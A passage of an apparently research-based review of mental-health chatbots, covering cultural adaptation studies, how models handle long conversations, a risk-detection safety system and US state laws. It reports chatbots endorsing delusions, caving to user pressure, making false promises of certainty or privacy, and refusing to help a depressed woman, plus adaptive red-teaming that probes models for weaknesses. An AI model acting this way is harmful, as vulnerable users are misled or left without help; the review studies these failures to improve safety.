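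Heim and colleagues randomly assigned 222 people to the surface or the deep version of the Albanian app. Only five people in one group and six in the other finished the third session, and only 18 people in total completed the final questionnaires, so the trial can't show whether deep adaptation helps. Step-by-Step had worked in two large trials in Lebanon, where trained helpers contacted users every week. In the Albanian trial, helpers mostly waited for users to contact them. This difference may have mattered more than the cultural content.

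### Training on local data

A study of an adapted chatbot can measure whether people approve of it, whether judges rate its replies highly, or whether users' symptoms improve.

One way to adapt a language model is to train it on local material. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that Psy-LLM's developers started with two Chinese models, PanGu and WenZhong, and that psychologists verified the question-and-answer pairs used for fine-tuning. This check covered the quality of the training material, not of the chatbot's replies.

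Emohaa's developers fine-tuned it on Chinese translations of conversations with trained human supporters. Olisaeloka and colleagues group this with the use of local data, but it is closer to surface adaptation, because a translated conversation can be in fluent Chinese and still contain advice that made sense to a supporter in another culture.

In Malaysia, CareBot's developers trained its emotion detector on five labelled datasets, then adapted it to the local language and culture. This might help the chatbot detect when a user is upset, but it must also give a suitable reply. Tailoring reportedly improved users' engagement and experience, which reflect their approval of the chatbot.

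Wellness Buddy, the Kenyan student chatbot, was trained on unadapted data, but it differs from CareBot in too many other ways for a comparison to show what local data contributes.

### Prompting with local examples

Local material can also go into the prompt. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, collected 625 requests for help in Bangladesh from Facebook groups, a television advice programme and a student questionnaire. Two clinical psychologists wrote advice in Bengali for 188 of them, and three language models answered the other 437.

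The prompt told each model to act as a compassionate adviser and to consider Bangladeshi traditions, religion and family relationships. It included answers by the psychologists as examples, and asked the model to reason about the user's situation before replying. Another model, Grok 4, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on empathy, cultural fit, clarity and ethics. These are the scores for cultural fit:

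| Model | Plain prompt | With examples | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The examples alone produced at least half of each model's improvement. A small organisation could therefore get much of the benefit by asking local clinicians to write a few good example answers. Even with the full prompt, cultural fit was the lowest of each model's four scores. The psychologists averaged 4.6, but they answered different cases, which may have been easier or harder.

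The study measured quality as judged by Grok, which was least reliable on the topics where mistakes are most dangerous. Its agreement with psychologists was 0.71 overall, where 1 is perfect, but 0.57 for self-destructive thoughts and 0.59 for sexual abuse. Before the test, the researchers had also rewritten dialect, abbreviations and emojis in the requests as standard Bengali, which removed some of the ways people in Bangladesh write about distress.

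### Building on a local ethic

*An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the therapy itself to Ubuntu, an African philosophy that ties a person's wellbeing to that of the community. The researchers reworked behavioural activation and cognitive restructuring around community and spiritual life, then fine-tuned a model on the adapted material. A chatbot of this kind might suggest cooking for a neighbour where a standard CBT chatbot suggests a walk.

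They also made surface changes, such as using simpler language. Their idea of cultural context includes greeting users with "Sawubona", addressing them as "Mama" or "Tata", and referring to the Bible or to ancestors.

This is a more ambitious adaptation than the Bengali prompt, but its evaluation also measured only how good the conversations were judged to be. The researchers scored the conversations automatically and used case studies informed by experts, and clinical psychologists supervised the work. The researchers have not yet tested the model with users. Their evaluation can show that the model follows Ubuntu as they interpret it, but not that this approach would suit, for example, a student who moved to Johannesburg to get away from her relatives' demands.

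### Designing with local users

Local users could point out such problems before launch, but a chatbot can have a local name and speak the local language even if they had no part in shaping it. *An AI-Powered Culturally Aware Chatbot for Stress Detection and Wellness Support* (Bashir and Afzal, 2026) describes Sukoon, a chatbot for Pakistani university students. The student fills in a 20-question form, a classifier rates their stress as low, moderate or high, and a language model adjusts its tone to the rating.

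The classifier was trained on 1,100 survey responses from a public collection that Bashir and Afzal acknowledge does not represent Pakistani students. The cultural adaptation is a prompt instructing the model to use Urdu expressions where appropriate and to be sensitive to family expectations, money worries and strict hierarchies between teachers and students. The developers work at a Pakistani university and may know their students well, but they do not report involving students in the design.

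The classifier's second most useful predictor of stress was students' relationships with their teachers. Bashir and Afzal connect the finding to hierarchy in Pakistani education. Only data that represents Pakistani students can show this result.

The researchers tried the chatbot on invented messages and in some informal usability tests, and judged its replies appropriate. They plan a proper study with students, but until then there is no reliable evidence even that users approve of it.

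### Can AI do the adapting?

A language model can adapt a few pages to a culture in minutes, while a psychologist may need hours. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) tested whether readers would notice a difference between AI and human adaptations. They took two Swedish texts from online CBT, one about gradually facing a feared situation and one about noticing automatic thoughts. AI and a psychologist with a Syrian background each translated both texts into Arabic and adapted them, following almost identical instructions. The psychologist took four and a half hours.

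The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, mostly living in Sweden, Denmark and Germany. About a third were second-generation. Each read two texts without knowing who had written them and rated their cultural relevance on a scale from 5 to 25, as well as how acceptable they were.

For the first text people read, the AI versions averaged about 18.5 for cultural relevance and the psychologist's versions 16.4, a statistically significant difference. For the second text, the averages were 18.2 and 17.9, which did not differ significantly. Acceptability did not differ significantly for either text.

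This is decent evidence that AI can match one psychologist's work in the judgment of general readers. The result may not hold for another psychologist or for a language with less training text than Arabic. The study measured approval from raters who were not patients. The raters didn't read a plain translation, so the results can't show that either adaptation improved on one.

### The trial with Afghan women

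In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues report randomly assigning 60 women in Afghanistan to three groups of 20 in January 2024. One group chatted for an hour with standard GPT-4, another with GPT-4 instructed to be a "supportive listener", and the third went on a waiting list. The women completed a 14-item questionnaire about symptoms of anxiety and depression before the chat and a week after it. Scores range from 0 to 42, and higher scores mean worse symptoms.

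| Group | Average before | Average a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 |
| Standard GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 |

The supportive listener group improved significantly, and the standard GPT-4 group got significantly worse. The waiting-list group also got somewhat worse, so the trial does not show that standard GPT-4 was more harmful than no chat.

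These are striking results for a single hour, but the groups were small and started at different levels, with the supportive listener group scoring highest and the standard GPT-4 group lowest. Their scores were therefore likely to move somewhat towards the middle by chance, although this would not explain why the order reversed.

The trial also provides very little evidence about cultural adaptation. The supportive listener's instructions were to be kind, use simple English, accept the women's choices and avoid pressing them about traumatic memories. Two Afghan researchers checked that the replies were suitable, but most of these instructions would suit a survivor of violence anywhere. Standard GPT-4, by contrast, replied to a woman who felt depressed that it was "unable to provide the help that you need". The supportive listener may have done better simply because it didn't refuse to help.

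The women's own ratings fit this explanation. They gave the two chatbots almost identical scores for understanding them (13.0 and 12.9), but rated the supportive listener's responses as more comforting and encouraging. If the instructions had given GPT-4 a better grasp of Afghan life, the ratings for understanding would probably have risen too.

Participants had to be proficient in English, have literacy above a high-school level, and own a phone or computer with internet access, so a woman who reads only Dari could not have taken part. The chatbots also kept no memory of the conversation, partly to protect privacy, even though the chats were an hour long.

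### Does adaptation turn a culture into a template?

A developer who adapts a chatbot for a group has to decide what the group is like. That description can become outdated, or it can fit only some of the people in the group. For example, a chatbot built for people like Fang would irritate Jing.

The Albanian app had this problem despite careful preparation. In *Why Did Our Trial Not Work Out?*, Heim, Ademi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 Albanian speakers who had not been in the trial. The younger ones would have preferred the app in French or German, while the older ones saw little benefit in using an app for distress. The app used standard Albanian because the developers could not accommodate both main dialects, and interviewees disagreed about this choice. Several older people could not relate to the main character's story, which made them feel interchangeable.

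Nationality and ethnicity also get more attention than other differences. In *Las adaptaciones culturales de la psicoterapia*, García-Martínez (2025) argues that religion and social class are even less visible in adapted therapy. A greeting that mentions God may please one Pakistani student and alienate another, and advice to see a private psychologist is useless to someone who can't pay.

Defenders of adaptation can reply that users can correct a chatbot more easily than a leaflet. A user can say that she dislikes being called "Mama", ask for another dialect, or explain that she isn't religious. It may then be better to start with a style that suits most users than with a generic one.

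This reply works well for surface features, which users can see, but less well for deep ones. If a chatbot assumes that a woman will involve her family, she may never learn that it could have told her how to see a doctor alone. Other users will be too polite to object, or will stop using the chatbot before correcting anything, as most users of the Albanian app did.

Developers can reduce the risk by offering cultural adaptations as options. The deep version of the Albanian app let people choose expressions for their distress and its possible causes from a list, or write their own, but one interviewee thought some people would not know what to choose. A chatbot could offer and explain a few options in conversation, provided it remembers the user's answer.

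### What would show that adaptation helps

A randomised trial of deep cultural adaptation would compare two versions of a chatbot that have the same model, therapy, language and warmth, and differ only in whether they are deeply adapted. The unadapted version should be a good translation, because outperforming a clumsy one would be weak evidence that the adaptation helps.

Studies would also benefit from including people from another culture who read the same language. If a version adapted for Moroccans helps Moroccans more than the plain version does, but helps Iraqis no more than the plain version, cultural fit is the likely reason. If the adaptation benefits both groups equally, the adapted version may just be better written. Another group could use a chatbot that starts with no cultural assumptions and asks users about their preferences, which would test whether adapting a chatbot in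 advance has any benefit beyond asking.

Such a trial has to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of g between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people to finish:

people per group ≈ 16 / g²

A trial would need about 60 participants per group to detect an advantage of 0.52, as in the nine therapy studies, and about 156 per group to detect one of 0.32. A trial with 20 per group, like the one in Afghanistan, could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 or more. If only 8% of participants finished, as with the Albanian app, researchers would have to enrol almost 2,000 per group to detect an advantage of 0.32.

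Even after people have used a chatbot for several weeks, standard symptom questionnaires may miss some of the benefit. In Hall and colleagues' meta-analysis, only one research team had measured culturally specific forms of distress, such as neck-focused panic among Cambodian refugees. A Cambodian user could get much better in the way that matters most to her while her PHQ-9 score hardly changes.

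## What context-awareness means and how it fails over long conversations

A user tells a chatbot that everyone would be better off if she went to sleep and didn't wake up. Forty messages later, she writes, "My mum has the baby this weekend, so I can finally rest." A chatbot that had only the second message could reasonably treat it as good news. Given the earlier message, "finally rest" may be a warning, and so may the fact that someone else has the baby. She may only want to sleep, but the chatbot can't know that without asking, so a good reply would ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide.

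Context-awareness means using earlier messages, the user's history and the user's present circumstances to interpret a message and choose a reply.

### Four kinds of context

| Kind of context | Where the chatbot gets it | What it might add to the message about the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | The conversation in the model's context window | She wrote that others would be better off without her |
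| Past sessions | Notes or conversations that the program saved | She said in April that she sends the baby away when she feels worst |
| Clinical history | The user, or a health record | She went to hospital after a suicide attempt two years ago |
| Present circumstances | The user, the account or the phone | She is alone until Monday, and the nearest clinic is closed |

A chatbot can usually use earlier messages in the current conversation, but it can use past sessions only if the program saved information from them. Clinical history is the hardest context to get, and it can change what a message means. "I slept three hours and feel fantastic" is probably a joke from a new parent, but it could be a sign that a manic episode is starting in someone with bipolar disorder. Present circumstances, such as age and country, mostly determine what help to offer. For example, a 15-year-old may need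 a different service from an adult.

### Having context and using it

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, examined what happens when advice isn't tailored to the person asking. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies twice, first with only the recent messages and then with a profile of the user as well. The profile was drawn from earlier conversations and covered things like chronic illness, state of mind and money.

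The judge rated roughly one in five conversations as high-risk without the profile. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About one in four conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for that person. The increase was largest for fitness advice, since a diet that suits most people can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and second largest for conversations about emotional wellbeing.

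The study is unusually valuable because it uses real conversations, but it can't show whether ChatGPT ignored relevant facts it had or started a new conversation without them. The profile contained everything a user had revealed before, whether or not the program had passed it on. Having a list of the user's vulnerabilities may also have made the judge more likely to find danger, and no clinician checked its ratings. The results are a good argument for giving chatbots more context, but weaker evidence that they misuse the context they have.

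*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of misuse. The researchers simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each with six models. Each simulated user became more distressed and, in the last four turns, expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. The researchers tested the same simulated users with and without a delusion, such as a belief that suffering served a spiritual mission.

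When the researchers told the models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models recognised it in at least 88% of the final turns, even when the user was delusional, but some still failed to respond to it. In the ordinary test, without this instruction, the small open model OLMo 3 7B directed the user to help at least once during the final turns in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3 30B, the shares were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no such problem and suggested help more often when the user was delusional. Testing only whether the models could recognise distress would have missed these differences in how they responded.

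### Does length itself wear a model down?

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) used 50 simulated patients to test whether Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat gradually abandon professional limits. Each conversation ended after 20 turns, or earlier if the model crossed a boundary, for example by taking on the role of a therapist, agreeing with a harmful belief or presenting itself as the user's main support.

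The researchers applied pressure in two ways. In the fixed version, the patient followed a planned path from everyday worries to more difficult requests, regardless of the model's replies. In the adaptive version, another model searched each reply for weaknesses and used them to plan the patient's next message.

| Type of pressure | Conversations with a breach | Average turn of first breach | Breaches that promised certainty or zero risk |
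|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 87.3% | 9.21 | 56.5% |
| Adaptive | 88% | 4.64 | 48.5% |

The most common breach was a promise such as "You will definitely be fine", though nobody can know that from a chat. For a person with panic disorder, such a promise can feed the same cycle of reassurance seen in OCD, and a person with a real medical problem may not see a doctor because of it.

The study is weaker evidence that conversation length itself causes breaches. In the fixed version, the patient asked for more as the conversation went on, so a breach at turn nine may reflect a harder message rather than the effect of the eight before it. The adaptive version produced about as many breaches in half the time, which suggests that the kind of pressure mattered more than the number of turns. GPT-5.2 also wrote the patients, played them and judged the replies. The researchers manually reviewed a sample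 of the conversations but did not report how often human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments.

#### Adding earlier messages

A better way to test the effect of conversation length is to keep the final part of a conversation the same and vary how much comes before it. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages. The model under test wrote a new reply to each user message, and another model checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

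When the researchers added 350 more of the earlier messages before the excerpts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. In a separate analysis, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of behaviour that suggested a personal relationship by about 6. Conversation length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm. The effects remained after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

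This is the strongest evidence here that a longer history can make replies worse, but it comes from a small group whose conversations had already gone badly. The automated judge also matched human decisions only 78% of the time. The earlier replies came mostly from GPT-4o, so newer models had to continue conversations they might have handled differently from the start.

Newer models can also do much better, so longer conversations don't have to be less safe. On the 20-message excerpts, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a 40-turn test by OpenAI on suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, but the October version remained fairly stable.

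#### Losing a correct answer

A user doesn't need to have a delusion, or to apply much pressure, for a model to give up a correct position. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions. A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chose correctly, the researchers suggested another wrong answer in each later turn and asked whether it wanted to switch. The chance of still being right after T turns is the product of the chances of holding firm at each one:

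P(still right after T turns) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If a model keeps the right answer 90% of the time when a user suggests a wrong one, it will still have the right answer after five such suggestions only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The same model will probably look reliable in a short test.

The researchers also removed the right answer, so that the model should have chosen "none of the above" and kept to it. This was harder. On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, presenting the options one by one instead of all together reduced accuracy by an average of 16.4 percentage points when one option was right and 32.4 when none was. On published clinical cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 2.3 points when one option was right and 29.5 when none was.

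A similar failure could easily happen in a conversation about mental health. Suppose a user asks whether her exhaustion is a thyroid problem, then ADHD, then bipolar disorder. The chatbot should say each time that it can't tell from a chat, but it may do so twice and then agree with the third suggestion. When models in the study switched away from "none of the above", they were often about as likely to accept a wrong suggestion as the right one. The study used multiple-choice questions from users who showed no distress, so its percentages don't apply directly to therapy-like conversations.

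### Conversations about delusions

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same conversation history. To create it, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who came to believe that the world was a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant wrote the chatbot's replies. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee record evidence for his belief.

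The researchers tested each model with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, presenting the earlier replies as the model's own. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies, and the same history led them to intervene more strongly. They often used the existing relationship with Lee, for example by admitting that earlier replies had been mistaken, so that a change of course would feel less like a betrayal.

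Human raters scored the replies, which avoids some problems with automated judges. But the study used only one invented story, and the longer history was also more delusional. The study can therefore show that models respond differently to the same history, but it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He started with mild, strange experiences and gradually became psychotic, and the AI itself became part of his beliefs. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat the messages as a possible clinical problem. The researchers also counted the days on which each model advised him to use the chatbot less or stop using it.

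| Model | First day it treated the messages as a clinical problem | Days it advised stepping away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also never recognised a clinical problem. As the user got worse, they offered him more emotional support but did not question what was happening to him.

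A chatbot can respond too early. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature, because by day three the user had reported only mild experiences. A user who makes a few odd remarks and gets a psychiatric explanation and advice to leave may switch to a more agreeable chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that in psychotherapy, ending treatment too early is associated with worse outcomes.

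The two GPT-5.1 models had the opposite problem. They eventually recognised that the user was unwell and comforted him, but never advised him to step away from a chatbot that had become part of his delusion. Claude Opus 4.5 combined comfort with that advice, which seems the most sensible approach. But the raters often disagreed about how supportive a reply was, and the study tested each model in only one conversation, so it can't show that this approach works best.

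To study the user's side of such conversations, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built simulated users from real Reddit users' posts and ran 34-turn conversations between them and three models. Delusion-related language increased for simulated users whose source posts contained such language, but stayed stable or declined for the others. This is only weak evidence about people, since a language model that imitates troubled posts may escalate by itself. The simulation is more useful for testing safeguards. The increase was much smaller when the researchers had the chatbot adjust its replies to how delusional the user's language currently was.

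### Why the same history can help or mislead

A language model picks up patterns from the text in its context window, including its own earlier replies. If the last hundred replies agreed with the user, another agreeable reply becomes more likely. This can make a model more sycophantic as the conversation grows, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

But the same history contains evidence that something is wrong. A first message about living in a simulation could come from a philosophy student. After a hundred messages in which Lee sleeps badly, withdraws from people and tries to edit reality, illness is a much better explanation. According to Nicholls and colleagues, a model can treat the history "as a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate".

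Aquilina and colleagues found that when a user was delusional, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer suggestions to get help (a correlation of −0.44). When the user was distressed but not delusional, longer runs were associated with slightly more suggestions to get help (+0.26). Comforting the user was associated with fewer such suggestions in both kinds of conversation, so it doesn't explain the difference.

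If a user says she is exhausted and lost her job, a chatbot can safely accept that and build on it. But if a user says the neighbours are sending him signals, replying "Let's work out what the signals mean" accepts a delusion, and each such reply makes it more awkward to suggest a doctor later. This may explain why accepting a user's premise is correlated with failure. The correlation doesn't prove that accepting the premise caused the failure, but SIM-VAIL's finding that one safer reply slightly improved the later ones supports that idea.

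Telling a model to look for distress reduced harmful replies to ordinary distressed users, but most of the benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. Having the model check for delusions and then write itself guidance on how to respond worked better, but the small models were unreliable at detecting delusions. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly detected them in 62% of turns without delusions, and OLMo 3 7B missed 80% of real ones.

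Asking a model to summarise the conversation before replying made it less likely to suggest help. Models that wrote a summary also seemed to confirm delusions more often, which Aquilina and colleagues suggest may be because the summary repeated the delusion. This matters for chatbots with memory, since saved notes are often summaries. A note saying "User is investigating signals from the neighbours" would be harmful, while "User has slept badly for two weeks and believes the neighbours are sending him signals" would be much safer.

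### The Sword Health system

A model that has agreed with a user for a hundred messages may not be the best tool for detecting whether the conversation has gone wrong. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sword Health that uses separate software for this. The software works alongside the model that writes the replies, so a developer can replace that model without rebuilding the rest.

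1. **Classifier.** A small language model reads each new message from the user together with all the earlier turns. It labels the message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible, so it raises many false alarms.
2. **Verification.** A larger model, GPT-5-chat, examines each flagged message. It dismisses figures of speech, academic discussion and accounts of past events with no sign of present risk.
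3. **Protocol-guided reply.** If the second model confirms the risk, the system adds instructions to the prompt of the model that is talking to the user. These tell it how to acknowledge what the user said, what to ask and which crisis services to mention. If the signal is ambiguous, the model should ask for clarification first. The system also keeps track of the risk over the next few turns, so that the chatbot neither drops the subject nor starts the protocol again each time.

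The classifier would receive the message about a restful weekend together with the earlier remark about not waking up, and could flag the two together. The second model would assess whether this looked like a present risk. The chatbot would then get instructions to ask about suicide, and could mention the baby and her mother in the same reply. A fixed message with a helpline number, by contrast, would interrupt the conversation.

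The verification step seems worthwhile. On a public dataset of single messages, the classifier alone wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. Adding the second model reduced this to 1.6%, while the share of risky messages caught fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. The benefit was smaller on a dataset of Reddit posts.

#### How the researchers tested it

The researchers created 200 simulated patients from posts about mental health and had a language model play them in conversations with GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5 27B. The two versions of each conversation were identical until the system first confirmed a risk. After that, one continued with the protocol and the other without it. Five licensed psychologists marked where they saw risk and rated how the chatbot had responded. They didn't know that the study was comparing two versions.

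| What the system had to detect | Sensitivity (share of risky cases it flagged) | Specificity (share of safe cases it left alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk anywhere in a conversation | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Risk in a particular turn | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Timing explains most of the difference between the two sensitivities. In 55% of the risky conversations, the system first flagged the same turn as the psychologists. It was one turn late in 14% and at least two turns late in 21%, and it missed 8% altogether. When more than one psychologist saw risk in a conversation, they chose the same starting turn 61% of the time. But a delay can still matter, because a user who mentions suicide may close the app before the chatbot asks about it.

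The system also improved the replies. The estimated chance that a psychologist would rate the response to risk as proper escalation rose from 62.9% to 88.5% with GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% with Qwen3.5. The size of the GPT-5-chat gain is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 7 to 50 percentage points, and the psychologists agreed only moderately on what counted as proper escalation. Without the system, the most common failure was a response that recognised the risk but didn't do enough about it.

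These results are promising, but Sword Health funded the study, most of the researchers work there, and all the patients were simulated. Someone in a real crisis may write less clearly than a language model instructed to tell a particular story. The researchers also counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist saw a risk. When they required a majority instead, the share of the system's harm-to-others flags that were correct fell from 84% to 55%.

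### How many flags would be right

A sensitivity of 0.92 doesn't mean that 92% of flagged conversations carry a risk. That share also depends on how common risk is. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations, and 100 of them carry a risk. The system would correctly flag 92 of the 100 and miss 8. It would also wrongly flag 15% of the other 9,900, which is 1,485:

share of flags that are right = 92 / (92 + 1,485) ≈ 6%

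In the study, 264 of the 400 conversations with the system (66%) carried a risk. The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to different rates of risk.

| Risky conversations out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,600 (as in the study) | 6,072 | 510 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 920 | 1,350 | 41% |
| 100 | 92 | 1,485 | 6% |

The real figure could be higher than 6%, because the safe conversations in the study came from posts about mental health, which are harder to classify than a conversation about a spreadsheet. If specificity were 0.98 and sensitivity stayed the same, there would be 198 false alarms instead of 1,485, and about 32% of the flags would be correct. For a system that reads many ordinary conversations, a small improvement in specificity can help more than a large improvement in sensitivity.

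Whether 1,485 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot asks one careful question, a user who is fine can say so and carry on. If every flag goes to a counsellor, staff have to read 1,577 conversations to find the 92 true alarms. If a flag blocks the app or sends the police, the false alarms could do more harm than the system prevents. Areias and colleagues rated escalation only in conversations that carried a risk, so their study doesn't show how people would react to unnecessary questions.

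### Memory, sensing and privacy

The Sword Health system treats each conversation separately. If a user says she feels hopeless in three conversations over three weeks, the system would have to judge each one on its own. Memory could help it connect them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that in most of the cases of harm they documented, the user had already revealed the information that could have prevented it. Without memory, people may also have to re-explain a bereavement each time they open the app, which can be painful.

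Memory can also keep a harmful conversation going. Without it, a user has to explain his theory again in each new chat, and may get a more sceptical answer. With memory, the chatbot can return to the same theory, and even the same name and personality, for months. Nicholls and colleagues argue that delusions involving AI could not have taken their present form without such continuity. Neither their study nor *DelusionEval* tested the memory features of real products, so it is unclear how often memory helps users and how often it harms them in this way.

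Most of the experiments also accessed the models through developer interfaces. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares these interfaces with the apps and websites that people use, and notes that researchers almost never test those apps and websites.

Saved conversations also create privacy risks that are hard to remove. Moore and colleagues could check 20-message excerpts for identifying details by hand, but they found that they could not reliably anonymise much longer histories, and did not release them. Removing names isn't enough when someone has described a divorce, an employer and a rare illness over hundreds of messages. The most immediate danger may be at home, where a woman who has told a chatbot that her husband hits her could be at risk if he picks up her phone and sees a saved note about it.

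Chatbots can also mislead users about privacy. In one conversation from Cheng and colleagues, a simulated man who had recently stopped drinking asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as his private sponsor. The model agreed to nightly check-ins that would stay "just between you and me". A model can't control what the company stores or who can read it, so it should never make such a promise.

#### What a chatbot needs to know

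A chatbot can often benefit from context with much less data than it could collect. It needs to know a user's country to offer the right crisis line, but not her exact location. It needs to know whether she is a minor, but usually not her date of birth. For someone with bipolar disorder, it could remember that several nights of little sleep in a row are a warning sign, without keeping every conversation about them.

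A phone can also gather context by recording sleep, movement and location without the user saying anything. This could help a person who doesn't notice the start of a manic episode. But a new parent's sleep data might look alarming every night, and constant monitoring could make a person with paranoid beliefs much worse. Asking "How have you slept this week?" is usually a better first step, because the user can explain or decline to answer. Sensing is most appropriate when the user has chosen it while well, knows exactly what the phone records, and can turn it off.

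Memory should work in a similar way. Users should be able to see, correct and delete what the chatbot has saved, as they could in the Belgian assistant's editable "brain box". It would also help to offer conversations that leave no notes, and to hide sensitive conversations behind a separate lock. The drawback is that a user could delete a fact that would have alerted the chatbot to a crisis. But if people can't control what a chatbot remembers, they may not tell it about the crisis at all.

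### What a transcript can't show

Even remembering everything a user has written would give a chatbot only limited information about how she is. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that two people can write nearly the same words in very different states of mind. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while other patients express very strange thoughts and are no danger to anybody. A user may also stop sleeping or seeing friends because of a chatbot, even though none of its replies looks unsafe.

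The sensitivity of 0.92 measures how well the Sword Health system agreed with psychologists who read the same text, not how many people would have harmed themselves. Nearly all the evidence on long conversations has the same limitation.

Transcripts are still useful. Developers can read them to find replies that help someone plan to hurt themselves, which are unacceptable whether or not the person acts on them. Transcripts are also the only evidence available before a chatbot has any users. But researchers have to study the users themselves to find out whether a certain kind of conversation harms them.

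*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes two ways to do this. After short conversations, researchers could ask participants how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue, then check how they slept. Over longer periods, people could donate their conversations and let researchers link them to health records, including records of hospital admissions and self-harm. The first method is fairly cheap but can capture only small, short-term changes. The second could show whether people who have certain kinds of conversations become ill more often, though people who are already becoming ill may also talk to chatbots differently.

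Linking these records would combine two of the most private kinds of data a person has. The proposal therefore includes getting informed consent, collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately and restricting researchers to secure systems. Some people will still refuse, and those with paranoid beliefs may be especially likely to, so the data could underrepresent some of the users most at risk.

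## What the law requires

The United States has no federal statute on AI therapy, so the rules depend largely on the state. In Illinois, a developer would break the law by offering a chatbot to the public as therapy, even if it explained its questions, asked about family customs and remembered what users had told it. In Utah, the same developer would mainly have to make clear that the chatbot isn't human and protect what users type.

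### Bans, limits and labels

Published counts of the states that restrict AI therapy differ. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted six in October: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, listed seven in November, adding Colorado and Maine and leaving out Utah. Moen, who writes for an app company, included only laws with an available official text. Ruder counted bans and probably left out Utah because it permits mental health chatbots. But Ruder uses "ban" loosely, since the list also includes Tennessee, which restricts only advertising.

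Moen's six states fall into these groups:

| What the law does | States | What a company can still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Bans AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont | Therapy by a licensed person |
| Bans AI that claims to be a therapist, and AI "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care | Nevada | A chatbot made for other purposes that makes no such claim |
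| Bans advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Tennessee | The same chatbot, advertised differently |
| Allows mental health chatbots and regulates them | Utah | A chatbot that meets the rules on disclosure, data and advertising |

The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board summarises Nevada's law as forbidding AI systems from providing mental health care or claiming that they can. The summary leaves out the qualifier "specifically programmed", which probably excludes ChatGPT from the law, even when a user talks to it about her divorce. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $15,000.

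### Illinois and Utah

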